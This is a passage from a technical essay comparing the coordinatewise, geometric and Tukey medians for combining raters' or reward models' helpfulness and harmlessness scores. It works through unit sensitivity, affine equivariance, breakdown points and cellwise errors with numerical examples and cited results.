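v₁xᵢ₁ + v₂xᵢ₂ < v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ for every rater i

If either number is negative, we can reverse the sign of that criterion, since its median also changes sign, so that both numbers are zero or positive. By the definition of a median, a majority of raters score at least m₁ on the first criterion, and a majority score at least m₂ on the second. Two majorities of the same panel must share at least one rater. For that rater, the left side of the inequality is at least as large as the right, which is a contradiction.

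The result has a counterpart in voting theory. A site is Pareto optimal if no other site is closer to one participant without being farther from another. For Euclidean distance, the Pareto optimal sites are exactly the points of the hull. Goel and Hann-Caruthers credit *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems* (Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, 1992) with proving that, for an odd number of participants in two dimensions, coordinatewise medians are the only anonymous and strategyproof rules that are always Pareto optimal. The axes can again be any fixed perpendicular pair.

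For a panel with an even number of raters, the median also stays inside the convex hull of the reports if the developer uses midpoints, but it can fall outside if the developer uses the lower median. For example, reports of (10, 0) and (0, 10) have a lower median of (0, 0), which is well outside the line segment between them. This is one drawback of the lower median, although it handles curved scales better than midpoints do.

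The proof fails with three criteria because three majorities need not have a member in common. If the three raters in the earlier example, who each praise a different criterion, report (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0). Every rater's total is 10, as is the total of every point in the convex hull of the reports, but the median's total is 0. A competing response that every rater scores (1, 1, 1) would win by 3 to 0, even though all three raters prefer the first response by 10 to 3.

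Adding more raters doesn't prevent this. Three hundred raters in three equal groups, each praising a different quality, produce the same (0, 0, 0). The danger is greatest when raters specialise. Suppose the criteria measure privacy violations, fraud and incitement, and each of three raters is good at spotting only one of these harms. All three raters can then find a serious problem while the combined vector shows none.

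Rescaling the medians can restore a fixed total. *Settling the Score* (2023) studies a rule that divides a budget among candidates in proportion to their median scores. The paper proves that, with three candidates, this division is Pareto optimal when the number of voters is odd and at least three, but not when it is even and at least four. Rescaling doesn't work when every median is zero, because the total stays zero.

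The increase in total distance is also bounded. The point (0, 0, 0) has a total distance of 30 from the three raters, 22% more than the best possible point's 24.5. Jia gives an upper bound of √(6√3 − 8) times the minimum, or about 55% more, for any number of participants and dimensions, and proves that no anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst case than the coordinatewise median.

Staying inside the hull ensures that a response's combined total lies between the lowest and highest totals that individual raters gave it. But even with two criteria, a response can still lose when every rater prefers it. Suppose three raters give one response (1, 10), (10, 1) and (1, 1), and another response (5, 5), (5, 5) and (0, 0). Every rater gives the first response the higher total, by 11 to 10, 11 to 10 and 2 to 0. The coordinatewise medians are (1, 1) and (5, 5), so the second response wins by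 10 to 2.

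## How does rescaling one criterion move the geometric median?

Rescaling one criterion can change which rater the geometric median follows and which response wins. Rotating the criteria only re-expresses the same median in the new coordinates, whereas the coordinatewise median can change under rotation but not under rescaling, apart from the change of units.

Rotating the raters' points rotates the geometric median with them, because the median is defined only by distances. A rotation R preserves the length of every vector, so ‖Rxᵢ − Rz‖ = ‖xᵢ − z‖ for every rater i and every candidate point z. The point with the smallest total distance therefore still has the smallest total after it is rotated. Shifts also preserve distances. Multiplying all the criteria by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the rescaled point still has the smallest total. El-Mhamdi and colleagues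 prove equivariance under all three changes with this argument.

In the three-rater example, response A's geometric median is (5.37, 4.55). Replacing helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum and difference gives a median of (9.92, 0.82), which converts back to the same point. The same replacement lowers the total of the coordinatewise median from 11 to 9.

Multiplying only the helpfulness scores by a factor s changes the distance between a rater's scores and a candidate point from √(a² + b²) to √(s²a² + b²), where a and b are their differences in helpfulness and harmlessness. A large s increases the distance to raters who differ from the point mainly in helpfulness but hardly affects the distance to those who differ mainly in harmlessness. The geometric median minimizes the total distance, so it may move. Multiplying both criteria by the same factor only rescales the median along with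 the scores, so only the ratio of the two units matters. For example, doubling the helpfulness scores has the same effect as halving the harmlessness scores.

Some other rotation-equivariant rules are also not equivariant when criteria are rescaled separately. *The quarter median* (2022) studies one of them, a coordinatewise median taken along specially chosen axes. Another is Grübel's average of the coordinatewise median over all rotations.

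Handling rotations also does not cover every redefinition of the criteria. Suppose new instructions again add half a point of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness. This mixing changes distances, so it is not a rotation. After subtracting the credit, response A's geometric median moves from (5.37, 4.55) to (4.62, 5.24). Its total barely changes, from 9.92 to 9.86, but only because the two movements happen to nearly offset.

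### Equal pulls in changing directions

The total distance is smallest where its rate of change is zero in every direction. The distance ‖z − xᵢ‖ grows fastest when z moves directly away from rater i's vector, and it then grows by one unit for each unit moved. Setting the combined rate of change to zero gives

(x₁ − z)/‖x₁ − z‖ + … + (xₙ − z)/‖xₙ − z‖ = 0

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) uses this equation to define the spatial median of a sample under mild conditions. Each term is one of the unit pulls in the force picture, an arrow of length 1 that points from z to one rater's score vector.

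The formula is undefined when z is exactly at rater j's vector, because that rater's arrow then has no direction. In that case, z is the geometric median if the other raters' arrows sum to an arrow no longer than 1, since rater j's pull can offset any force up to that size.

The Varignon frame, a mechanical device, works on the same principle. Strings run from a common knot through holes in a board, one at each score vector, and equal weights hang from their ends. Apart from friction, the knot settles at the geometric median. Rescaling helpfulness stretches the pattern of holes along that axis. The weights stay equal, but the strings now leave the knot at different angles.

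The median depends only on the angles of these pulls. If rater 3 reported a vector twice as far from the median in the same direction, the pull would be the same and the median would not move. But rescaling a criterion changes the direction of every pull that is not horizontal or vertical.

The table shows the pulls on the point (5.37, 4.55) in the original units and after halving the helpfulness scores. The first number in each pair is the pull along the helpfulness axis, and the sums come from unrounded figures.

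| | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (−0.79, 0.62) | (−0.54, 0.84) |
| Rater 2 | (−0.14, −0.99) | (−0.07, −1.00) |
| Rater 3 | (0.93, 0.37) | (0.78, 0.62) |
| Sum | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0.47) |

Halving the helpfulness scores brings the raters closer together horizontally, so every pull becomes steeper. Raters 1 and 3 gave harmlessness scores above 4.55, and their upward pulls grow by 0.22 and 0.25. Rater 2 was already pulling almost straight down, so its downward pull barely grows. The median therefore moves up and to the right until the pulls cancel again, at (6.46, 5.58) in the original units.

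### The three-rater example at different scales

With (6.46, 5.58), response A totals 12.04 and beats the rival, which totals 10. In the original units, A totals 9.92 and loses. The rival's vector is (6, 4) in any units because all three raters agree on it.

The balance of pulls can also be rearranged to show how much each rater contributes. With dᵢ for the distance from rater i's vector to the median, it becomes

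z = (x₁/d₁ + … + xₙ/dₙ) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ)

The median is thus a weighted average of the score vectors, with each rater's weight proportional to 1/dᵢ. Rescaling a criterion changes the distances and therefore the weights.

| s | Helpfulness reported out of | Shares of raters 1, 2 and 3 | Median in original units | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0%, 0%, 100% | (9, 6) | 15 | A |
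| 0.5 | 5 | 21%, 21%, 58% | (6.46, 5.58) | 12.04 | A |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 24%, 35%, 41% | (5.70, 5.08) | 10.78 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 22%, 47%, 31% | (5.37, 4.55) | 9.92 | rival |
| 1.5 | 15 | 13%, 70%, 16% | (5.11, 3.45) | 8.56 | rival |
| 2 | 20 | 3%, 93%, 3% | (5.01, 2.33) | 7.34 | rival |
| 10 | 100 | 0%, 100%, 0% | (5, 2) | 7 | rival |

For s between 0.256 and 2.14, exact shares follow from the geometry of the triangle. They are proportional to

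- rater 1: 1/(40s + √3(32s² + 12))
- rater 2: 1/(40s + √3(24 − 16s²))
- rater 3: 1/(40s + √3(32s² − 8))

*A unified approach to a family of optimization problems in Banach spaces* (2025) notes that explicit solutions in the Euclidean plane are well known only for three and four points. For larger panels, a computer can start from a guess, calculate the weighted average with shares 1/dᵢ, and repeat the calculation from each new point until the point stops moving.

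The ranking reverses at s = 0.975, so multiplying every helpfulness score by 0.97 makes response A win. The two responses are close in the original units, but the range of possible totals for response A is wide, from 7 to 15, which are the totals that raters 2 and 3 gave it. No choice of units can push the total outside the range of the raters' own totals, because the geometric median is a weighted average of their scores and so lies in their convex hull. In the earlier example of three raters who each give 10 to a different criterion, the geometric median is (3.33, 3.33, 3.33), while the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0).

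Like the coordinatewise median, the geometric median ranks the first response below the second in the earlier example, even though every rater prefers the first. The first response's geometric median is (2.90, 2.90), which gives it a total of 5.80, compared with 10 for the second.

With reward models, developers can change s without choosing a scale. If all the harmlessness scores in the three-rater example were multiplied by 1.30, the factor for a rise in labeller agreement from 70% to 75%, the effect would be the same as setting s = 0.77, and response A would win with a total of 10.70. If the helpfulness scores were multiplied by 2.6, the ratio between the gaps for 90% and 70% agreement, the median would be exactly rater 2's vector.

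The scores alone can't determine which row of the table is right. *Multivariate Median Filters and Partial Differential Equations* (2015) raises the same problem in image processing, where each pixel can hold several values. It calls the use of the geometric median questionable if those values have no meaningful Euclidean structure, that is, no sensible way to measure distance across them. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores clearly lack such a structure. Developers can standardise the scores first, but this replaces one choice of units with another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues deliberately rescale in their "skewed" geometric median to discourage exaggeration.

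### When one rater's vector becomes the result

At both ends of the table, the median equals a single rater's vector. This holds over a range of s, and a rule about angles gives the limits of that range.

Two unit pulls at an angle θ add up to a pull of length 2cos(θ/2). For a third unit pull to cancel them, this length must be 1, so θ must be 120 degrees. The three pulls are therefore 120 degrees apart whenever the median of three vectors lies strictly inside their triangle. If the triangle has an angle of 120 degrees or more at one rater's vector, the other two pulls add up to a length of at most 1 there. That rater's pull can cancel them, so the median is that rater's vector.

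Seen from rater 2's vector, rater 1 is 4s units to the left and 6 up, and rater 3 is 4s to the right and 4 up. The angle between them is

arctan(2s/3) + arctan(s)

This angle is 79 degrees at s = 1 and reaches 120 degrees at s = 2.14. Once the helpfulness scale reaches that value, the median stays at exactly (5, 2).

When s is at most 0.256, the geometric median is exactly rater 3's vector, (9, 6). From that vector, both other raters lie to the left, rater 1 slightly higher and rater 2 lower. The angle between them is arctan(1/(4s)) + arctan(1/s), and the median stays at rater 3's vector as long as this angle is at least 120 degrees. Scoring harmlessness out of 100 while keeping helpfulness out of 10 has the same effect as s = 0.1, so this ordinary change of form moves the geometric median to (9, 6), while the coordinatewise median stays at (5, 6).

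Martini, Swanepoel and Weiß (2007), in *The Fermat-Torricelli problem in normed planes and spaces*, extend the 120-degree rule to other ways of measuring distance. Each way has its own "critical angles", which can depend on direction. Treating a change of units as a change in how distance is measured keeps the raters' scores fixed and alters the angle at which one rater's score becomes the median. This gives the same medians as rescaling the scores.

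### The dominant criterion

Rater 2 gave the middle helpfulness score, and rater 3 gave the middle harmlessness score. In any panel with an odd number of raters and distinct scores, increasing one criterion's scale moves the geometric median to the whole score vector of the rater with the middle score on that criterion.

To see why, let rater j have the middle helpfulness score and consider the pulls at rater j's vector. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the sizes of the gaps between raters i and j in helpfulness and harmlessness. After rescaling, rater i pulls at an angle φᵢ to the helpfulness axis, where

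tan φᵢ = bᵢ/(s·aᵢ)

As s grows, every angle shrinks towards zero. Half of the other raters then pull almost directly towards higher helpfulness and half towards lower, so their pulls nearly cancel. Once the sum of these pulls has length at most 1, rater j's vector is the geometric median.

This happens at a finite s, and there is a simple bound on it. Each pull differs from a perfectly horizontal one by an arrow of length 2sin(φᵢ/2), which is never more than tan φᵢ. The horizontal pulls cancel in pairs, so the remainder is at most the sum of the tangents. Rater j's vector is therefore certain to be the median if

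s ≥ the sum of bᵢ/aᵢ over all the other raters

For rater 2 the sum is 6/4 + 4/4 = 2.5, slightly above the exact threshold of 2.14. With more than two criteria, bᵢ is the Euclidean length of the gap across all criteria except the dominant one, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The rater in the middle on helpfulness now also sets the combined harmlessness score, even if that rater's view of harmlessness is unusual. Here that is rater 2, whose harmlessness score of 2 is the lowest of the three. With helpfulness out of 100, any harmlessness score from 0 to 10 that rater 2 gave would become the combined score, because the sum in the bound never exceeds 3.5 and s is 10. Response A's total could then be anything from 5 to 15, so rater 2 alone would decide whether it beats the rival. Raters 1 and 3 would matter only because their helpfulness scores put rater 2 in the middle.

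A larger panel gives more protection, but it is limited. Suppose five raters score a response (1, 8), (3, 8), (5, 0), (7, 8) and (9, 8). Four of them give it 8 for harmlessness, and the one who gives it 0 is in the middle on helpfulness. The median helpfulness is 5 at every s, by symmetry, while the harmlessness score falls steadily:

| s | Harmlessness of the geometric median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 |
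| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 11.5 or more | 0 |

The coordinatewise median gives (5, 8) throughout. In the original units, the geometric median also limits the effect of the single low score, as developers want from a median, and lowers the response's score by only 0.7 points. On a 100-point helpfulness scale, the same low score lowers it by 7 points. The breakdown point is one half in both cases, but a result on a 0-to-10 scale can be badly wrong without being arbitrarily far off.

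Ties change the outcome slightly. If several raters share the middle helpfulness score, with as many raters above them as below, the lines between their scores stay vertical at every s. As helpfulness comes to dominate, the harmlessness score approaches the median within this middle group. Five-point rating scales will often produce such groups, so a single rater is less likely to control the outcome.

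### Panels whose median does not depend on units

The argument about a dominant criterion requires an odd number of raters, since an even number has no single rater in the middle. With four raters and two criteria, the units don't matter. If no three of the four score vectors lie on a line, there are two possible arrangements.

In the first case, the four vectors are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. The geometric median is the point where the diagonals cross, a result that *Analytical solution of the weighted Fermat-Torricelli problem for convex quadrilaterals* (2014) credits to Fagnano. The raters at the two ends of each diagonal pull that point in opposite directions, so all four pulls cancel. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so the new diagonals cross at the rescaled position of the original crossing point. For example, if a fourth rater scores response A as (1, 2), the diagonals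 cross at (4, 3.5). The total is 7.5, and the rival wins whatever the units.

In the second arrangement, one vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and that inner vector is the median. To check this, take two of the three outer raters, whose pulls on the inner point form an angle θ of less than 180 degrees, and let c = cos(θ/2). Their pulls add up to an arrow of length 2c along the line that bisects the angle. The third rater pulls away from a direction somewhere between the first two, at an angle ψ of at most θ/2 to the bisector. The squared length of all three pulls together is

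1 − 4c(cos ψ − c)

Since cos ψ is at least c, this is never more than 1, so the median is at the inner rater's vector. That vector stays inside the triangle after rescaling, so the result holds in any units. Martini and colleagues state both results for every norm, meaning any measure of length that obeys a few basic rules. Each choice of units corresponds to one norm.

In the second arrangement, the result depends on one rater instead of on the units. If a fourth rater's vector for response A lies inside the triangle formed by the first three raters' vectors, the geometric median is the fourth rater's vector. Both (6, 5) and (5, 3) lie inside that triangle, so response A wins with a total of 11 if the fourth rater gives it (6, 5), but loses with a total of 8 if the rater gives it (5, 3).

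The protection also disappears with a third criterion. Four raters' scores can then form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid whose four faces are equilateral triangles, and their geometric median is its centre. Stretching the tetrahedron along the line from one corner through the centre tilts the pulls of the other three raters, so the pulls at the centre no longer cancel and the centre is no longer the median.

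The argument about diagonals extends to larger panels. If the raters can be paired so that the segments joining each pair all pass through one point, each pair's pulls cancel there. Adding a rater exactly at that point changes nothing. A panel that is symmetric about a centre is a special case in which the two members of each pair are also equally far from that point. For example, the panel (2, 3), (8, 7), (3, 8), (7, 2) and (5, 5) has geometric median (5, 5) for every s.

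A rater at the centre also makes the result less sensitive to small departures from symmetry. If the second rater in this panel reports (8, 10) instead of (8, 7), the pulls of the first two raters no longer cancel at the centre. But their combined pull is at most 0.44 for any s, which the fifth rater can offset, so the median is still (5, 5).

Rescaling also doesn't change which rater's vector is the median if all the vectors lie on one straight line and the number of raters is odd, because the median is then the middle vector along the line in any units. The vectors could lie on a line if raters differ only in strictness, and greater strictness lowers the two scores by amounts in a fixed ratio.

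Other kinds of symmetry do not guarantee that the median stays at the centre. El-Mhamdi and colleagues place three raters at the corners of an equilateral triangle with its centre at (0, 0) and one corner at (1, 0), then stretch the vertical axis by 2/√3, or about 1.15. At the centre, the rater on the right still pulls with a force of 1, but the leftward pull of the other two falls to 2/√5, or about 0.89, so the median moves to about (0.08, 0). Fischer and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a star-shaped data set whose geometric median is its centre. An affine map turns the data into another star but does not send the old median to the new star's centre.

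For large panels, the symmetry that matters is that of the distribution the raters' scores come from. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* covers distributions such as the multivariate normal, whose contours are ellipses around a common centre. Unless all the scores lie on one line through the centre, the centre is the unique geometric median. Rescaling a criterion turns the ellipses into other ellipses and moves the old centre to the new one, so the distribution's median is the same point whatever the units. A finite panel will be slightly lopsided by chance, so its median will still move a little when the units change, though less as the panel grows.

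Harmlessness scores are probably asymmetric in many of the cases that matter most. For example, most raters may see nothing wrong with a response and give it 9 or 10, while a few notice a serious danger and give it 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the mean, the coordinatewise median and the geometric median all coincide at the centre of a symmetric panel, so choosing among them makes no difference in that case. Developers have most reason to choose a median when the panel is asymmetric, and the units can then affect the geometric median.

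## What does the Tukey median gain and lose by ignoring units?

The Tukey median gives the same result in any units, even for a lopsided panel. It depends only on how many score vectors lie on each side of a line, and those counts stay the same because a change of units moves the vectors and the line together. But with three raters and two criteria, the Tukey median is usually the mean, so it gives no protection against a single bad rater. Larger panels give more protection, but the Tukey median still has other drawbacks.

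### Why the units drop out

Suppose a developer replaces every score vector x with Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix. Take any point z and a straight line through it. The map sends this line to another straight line, which passes through Az + b, and all the raters on one side of the old line end up on the same side of the new one. In symbols, for any direction w,

w·(Ax + b) ≥ w·(Az + b) exactly when (Aᵀw)·x ≥ (Aᵀw)·z

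where Aᵀ is the matrix A with its rows and columns exchanged. Because A is invertible, Aᵀw runs through every direction as w does. The smallest count over all directions is therefore the same in both panels, and Az + b is exactly as deep among the new vectors as z was among the old ones.

An affine map therefore moves the deepest region in the same way as the raters' points. The region's centre of gravity moves with it, because the map multiplies all areas by the same factor. The same proof works for more than two criteria, with planes or hyperplanes in place of lines.

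Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, list this invariance first among four properties they want any measure of depth to have. Roughly, the other three are that depth should be greatest at a centre of symmetry, fall as a point moves away from the deepest point, and approach zero as the point moves off to infinity.

By ignoring units, the Tukey median avoids a problem the geometric median has with the earlier panel, where five raters score a response (1, 8), (3, 8), (5, 0), (7, 8) and (9, 8). When helpfulness is put on a 100-point scale, the one rater who gave a 0 for harmlessness pulls the geometric median's harmlessness score down to 1.0. For the Tukey median, the deepest points are those on the segment from (3, 8) to (7, 8), which all have depth 2/5. The median is the midpoint of that segment in any units, which is (5, 8) in the original ones.

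### Panels of three, four and five raters

In the three-rater example, the score vectors for response A form a triangle. Any line through a point in the triangle has at least one rater on each side, counting raters on the line, and some line has only one rater on one side. So every point in the triangle ties at depth 1/3. The triangle's centre of gravity is the mean of the three score vectors, which gives response A (5, 5.33) and a total of 10.33. Response A beats the rival's 10 in any units, but rater 3 can still move the result anywhere because it is a mean.

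But with two criteria and four raters, no three of them on a line, the Tukey and geometric medians coincide. If the four vectors are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, both medians are the point where the diagonals cross. That point has depth 1/2, since every half-plane whose edge passes through it contains at least one end of each diagonal. Any other point lies off one of the diagonals, and a line through it parallel to that diagonal has at most one rater on the far side, so the point's depth is at most 1/4. If instead one rater's vector lies inside the triangle of the other three, both medians are that vector, which is the only point with depth 1/2.

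With five raters they differ again. Suppose raters 4 and 5 join the three-rater example and give response A (7, 9) and (2, 3). The five vectors are the corners of a pentagon, and its diagonals form a star. Each diagonal has one rater's vector on one side and two on the other. A point on the same side as the single vector has depth 1/5 at most. The points on the other side of all five diagonals form the small pentagon in the middle of the star, where the depth is 2/5. The small pentagon's centre of gravity is (4.91, 5.33).

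All five raters give the rival (6, 4), for a total of 10. Response A's result depends on the rule and, for the geometric median, on the units:

| Units | Geometric median | Total | Tukey median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness out of 100, harmlessness out of 10 | (5, 2) | 7 | (4.91, 5.33) | 10.24 |
| Both out of 10 | (4.74, 5.23) | 9.97 | (4.91, 5.33) | 10.24 |
| Helpfulness out of 10, harmlessness out of 100 | (9, 6) | 15 | (4.91, 5.33) | 10.24 |

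The table converts all results back to 10-point scales. The Tukey median's ranking no longer depends on the units, but it depends on the rule for breaking ties. The points in the small pentagon are equally deep, but their totals range from 7.6 to 13, so choosing some of them would make response A lose.

### Why three raters leave only the mean

Switching to another affine equivariant median would not help a panel of three raters who score two or more criteria. In 2010 the statistician David Tyler proved that, when a panel has at most one more rater than there are criteria, the mean is the only affine equivariant rule that treats all raters alike. The theorem assumes that the score vectors are in general position, which for three raters means that they do not lie on one line.

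The proof uses affine maps that swap raters. In the three-rater example, the map

(h, m) → (0.8h + 1.2m − 5.4, 0.3h − 0.8m + 8.1)

sends rater 1's vector (1, 8) to (5, 2), sends rater 2's vector (5, 2) to (1, 8), and leaves rater 3's vector at (9, 6). The panel contains the same three vectors before and after, so a rule that ignores who gave which vector must return the same result both times. But an affine equivariant rule must also move its result with the map. Both requirements can hold only if the result is a point that the map leaves in place.

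Those points form a line through rater 3's vector and (3, 5), the midpoint between raters 1 and 2. Swapping each of the other two pairs of raters gives another such line, and the three lines meet only at the mean.

The same argument works for k + 1 raters and k criteria. Every point is a weighted average of the raters' vectors for exactly one set of weights that add up to one (some weights may be negative). A map that swaps two raters exchanges their weights, so the point stays in place only if those weights are equal. Since this holds for every pair, all the weights are equal. With fewer raters, the vectors fill only part of the space, such as a plane within three dimensions. A map can keep that part fixed and move every other point farther from it, so the result has to lie in that part. The rest of the proof is the same.

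The theorem applies to many realistic panels. If five reward models score responses on four or more criteria, a developer who requires affine equivariance can only average their score vectors, unless those vectors are degenerate. Making the geometric median affine equivariant doesn't avoid this restriction, and the method in *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* requires more than k + 1 data points for k criteria.

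But the map above blends the two criteria, so nobody would use it to change units. The coordinatewise median treats all raters alike and is equivariant under every rescaling, yet it is not the mean. Tyler's theorem therefore does not prevent a developer from ignoring units. It applies only if the developer also wants equivariance under rotations, and therefore under every mixture of the criteria.

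The theorem also rules out having the advantages of both medians at once. With an odd panel, the coordinatewise median is equivariant under any increasing transformation of a criterion. A rule with this property must return, for each criterion, a score that some rater gave. If it returned any other value, a developer could bend the scale so that all the raters' scores stayed in place and only that value moved. For response A, however, an affine equivariant rule has to return a harmlessness score of 5.33, which no rater gave. So no rule for three raters and two criteria can have both properties and treat raters alike. (Always returning rater 1's vector has both, but it ignores everyone else.)

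Adding raters does not remove the conflict. The scores of any number of raters can form the corners of a regular polygon, tilted so that no corner shares a helpfulness or harmlessness score with the centre. A rotation that moves each corner to the next only reshuffles the raters, so an affine equivariant rule has to return the centre, the only point the rotation leaves fixed. Again, no rater gave either of the centre's scores.

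### Small changes that make the result jump

The Tukey median shares another problem with the other two medians. It ranks the second response higher in the earlier pair, although every rater prefers the first. The first response has scores of (1, 10), (10, 1) and (1, 1), so its Tukey median is the mean, (4, 4), with a total of 8. The second has scores of (5, 5), (5, 5) and (0, 0). Its Tukey median is (5, 5), which has a depth of 2/3 because two of the three raters agree exactly, and the total is 10.

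Now suppose rater 2 raises the second response's harmlessness score from 5 to 5.1. The three vectors now form a thin triangle instead of lying on a line, so the median is their mean, (3.33, 3.37). Raising one score by 0.1 has lowered the response's total from 10 to 6.70, and the first response now wins.

The mean is the only affine equivariant rule that treats raters alike and never jumps. The reason involves singular maps, which lose a dimension, such as the map from (h, m) to (h + m, 0). *Some facts about functionals of location and scatter* (Dudley, 2006) shows that with two or more criteria and any fixed number of raters, only the mean is equivariant under all singular maps as well as invertible ones. Dudley credits the central step to earlier work by Obenchain.

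Every singular map is a limit of invertible ones. For example, the map from (h, m) to (h + m, ε(h − m)) is invertible for any nonzero ε and approaches the singular map above as ε goes to zero. If a rule that is equivariant under invertible maps were continuous, it would also be equivariant under singular maps, and by Dudley's theorem it would have to be the mean.

This could matter for a small panel. Raters who differ mainly in strictness have score vectors close to a line, and with three raters the Tukey median switches from the mean to the middle vector when the vectors fall exactly on a line.

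### How many bad raters each median withstands

The coordinatewise and geometric medians both have a breakdown point of one half, but for different reasons. As long as honest raters are a majority, the coordinatewise median lies within the range of the honest scores on each criterion. The geometric median can't be moved arbitrarily far because, at a point very far from all the honest raters, their unit pulls point back in nearly the same direction, and a minority of bad raters can't cancel them. No shift-equivariant rule can have a higher breakdown point. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, credit Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw with proving that corrupting (n + 1)/2 of n raters, rounded down, is always enough to break such a rule.

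A smaller share of bad raters can move the Tukey median arbitrarily far. A point far beyond the honest raters has only bad raters on its far side, so its depth is at most their share of the panel. That can be enough to move the median, because there may be no point much deeper. In a panel of five, two bad raters can give a distant vector a depth of 2/5 by both submitting it. If the three honest vectors form a triangle and the distant one is not in line with two of them, no other point is deeper. The deepest region then stretches from the honest raters to the distant vector, and its centre of gravity moves away as the two bad raters move further out.

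For two criteria and vectors in general position, these are the smallest numbers of raters that someone has to corrupt to move each median without limit:

| Raters in the panel | Coordinatewise or geometric median | Tukey median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 |

The guaranteed breakdown point falls as criteria are added. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, prove that it is at least 1/(k + 1) for k criteria, which is 1/11 for ten. Under symmetry, the breakdown point can be as high as 1/3. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey’s halfspace median*, caution that the 1/3 figure comes from results for very large samples from symmetric, continuous distributions, and they seek the exact value for finite samples. A developer with a dozen raters and many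 criteria shouldn't rely on a breakdown point of 1/3.

For small panels, Tyler's theorem makes a low breakdown point inevitable, because one bad rater can break the mean. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes a better option for large panels, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which is affine equivariant and has a breakdown point of up to 50%. The MCD averages the score vectors of the h most tightly clustered raters, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. An affine map multiplies every determinant by the same factor, so it doesn't change which raters are selected.

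The MCD has its highest breakdown point when h = (n + k + 1)/2, rounded down. For three raters and two criteria, h is 3, and the MCD is the mean again. For 21 raters and two criteria, h is 12, so the other nine raters affect the location estimate only by being left out. That is a drawback if those nine noticed a danger the others missed, though a median can ignore a minority too.

### The cost of adding criteria

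Breakdown points measure only whether an error can become unlimited. To measure the error's size, Chen and Cherapanamjeri (2023), in *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation*, treat the scores as a sample from some distribution and use the Mahalanobis distance between an estimate and that distribution's mean. This distance divides the error in each direction by the distribution's spread in that direction, so it does not depend on units either.

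They assume only that the distribution has finite variance, and find that accuracy in Mahalanobis distance is worse by a factor of about √k than the best possible accuracy in ordinary distance. If a share η of the data is corrupt, the unavoidable error grows like √(kη), compared with √η for ordinary distance when the spread is at most 1 in every direction. These lower bounds apply to any estimator judged by Mahalanobis distance. For affine equivariant rules, they also carry over directly to ordinary distance on data with equal spread in all directions.

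The Tukey median does worse than this. Chen and Cherapanamjeri construct a distribution on which it misses the mean by at least √k/2 in Mahalanobis distance even with no corrupted data, a loss their own estimator avoids. To put their example in terms of raters, suppose 111 raters check a response for ten faults, scoring each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ten raters report no fault, eleven report only the first, and for each of the other nine faults, ten report only that fault. The report with only the first fault has a depth of 11/111, and every other point has at most 10/111. The Tukey median is therefore 1 for the first fault and 0 for the rest, although 100 of the 111 raters did not report the first fault. On that fault, the median is about three standard deviations from the mean.

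If one of the eleven raters leaves, all the groups are equal and the median moves back to the mean, which is 1/11 on every fault. The coordinatewise median is 0 on every fault in both cases, which may be just as bad, since nearly every rater saw a fault.

Chen and Cherapanamjeri say the Tukey median fails because it ignores how much the scores vary in different directions. In each direction, their replacement discards a small share of the points and calculates the mean and average deviation of the rest. It then finds the region that lies within two average deviations of the mean in every direction, and returns the centre of that region. This rule is also affine equivariant, so with three raters it too must return the mean.

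The √k factor matters more as the number of criteria, k, grows. It is 4 for 16 criteria but only 1.4 for two, where unknown constants in the bounds could easily outweigh it. The lower bounds for corrupt data cover only cases with more than three criteria. For those cases, Chen and Cherapanamjeri also prove that no rule can guarantee a bounded Mahalanobis error once the corrupt share reaches 1/(k + 1). This is compatible with the MCD's breakdown point of 50%, because the MCD's guarantee concerns a given set of scores in general position, whereas their result allows distributions that hardly vary in some directions.

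### When raters get single criteria wrong

All these breakdown points treat a rater as entirely honest or entirely corrupt. But a reward model may score helpfulness accurately and harmlessness badly. Statisticians call a single wrong entry in a vector a cellwise outlier, and with many criteria such errors can affect most of the vectors. In the review of cellwise outliers by Hubert and colleagues, an error rate of 5% per entry leaves 51% of vectors with at least one wrong entry when there are 14 variables, and 97% when there are 70.

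Suppose ten raters score a response on ten criteria, and the correct score on each criterion is 5, for a total of 50. Each rater mistakenly reports 955 on one criterion, and no two raters make the mistake on the same criterion. Every rater's scores then add up to 1,000. The Tukey and geometric medians both lie in the convex hull of the score vectors, so their totals are also 1,000. But nine of the ten scores on each criterion are correct, so the coordinatewise median is 5 on every criterion.

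Hubert and colleagues prove a general version of this. Corrupting about 1/k of the scores on each criterion is enough to move the result of any rotation-equivariant rule without limit. Changing one entry in each rater's vector can move all the vectors onto a distant hyperplane, and the result must then move there too. The coordinatewise median avoids this and keeps its breakdown point of one half.

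The loss comes from rotations alone, so the geometric median has it too. With two criteria the loss is almost zero, because 1/k is already one half. With ten criteria the difference is large, and it favours the coordinatewise median if developers train a separate reward model for each criterion, since a flaw in one model spoils only one entry. But looking at criteria separately can miss errors that show up only in combination. In a data set on cars discussed in the review, for example, one Fiat's recorded width is unremarkable by itself but too small for a car with its speed and acceleration.

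### Computing time and the other affine equivariant medians

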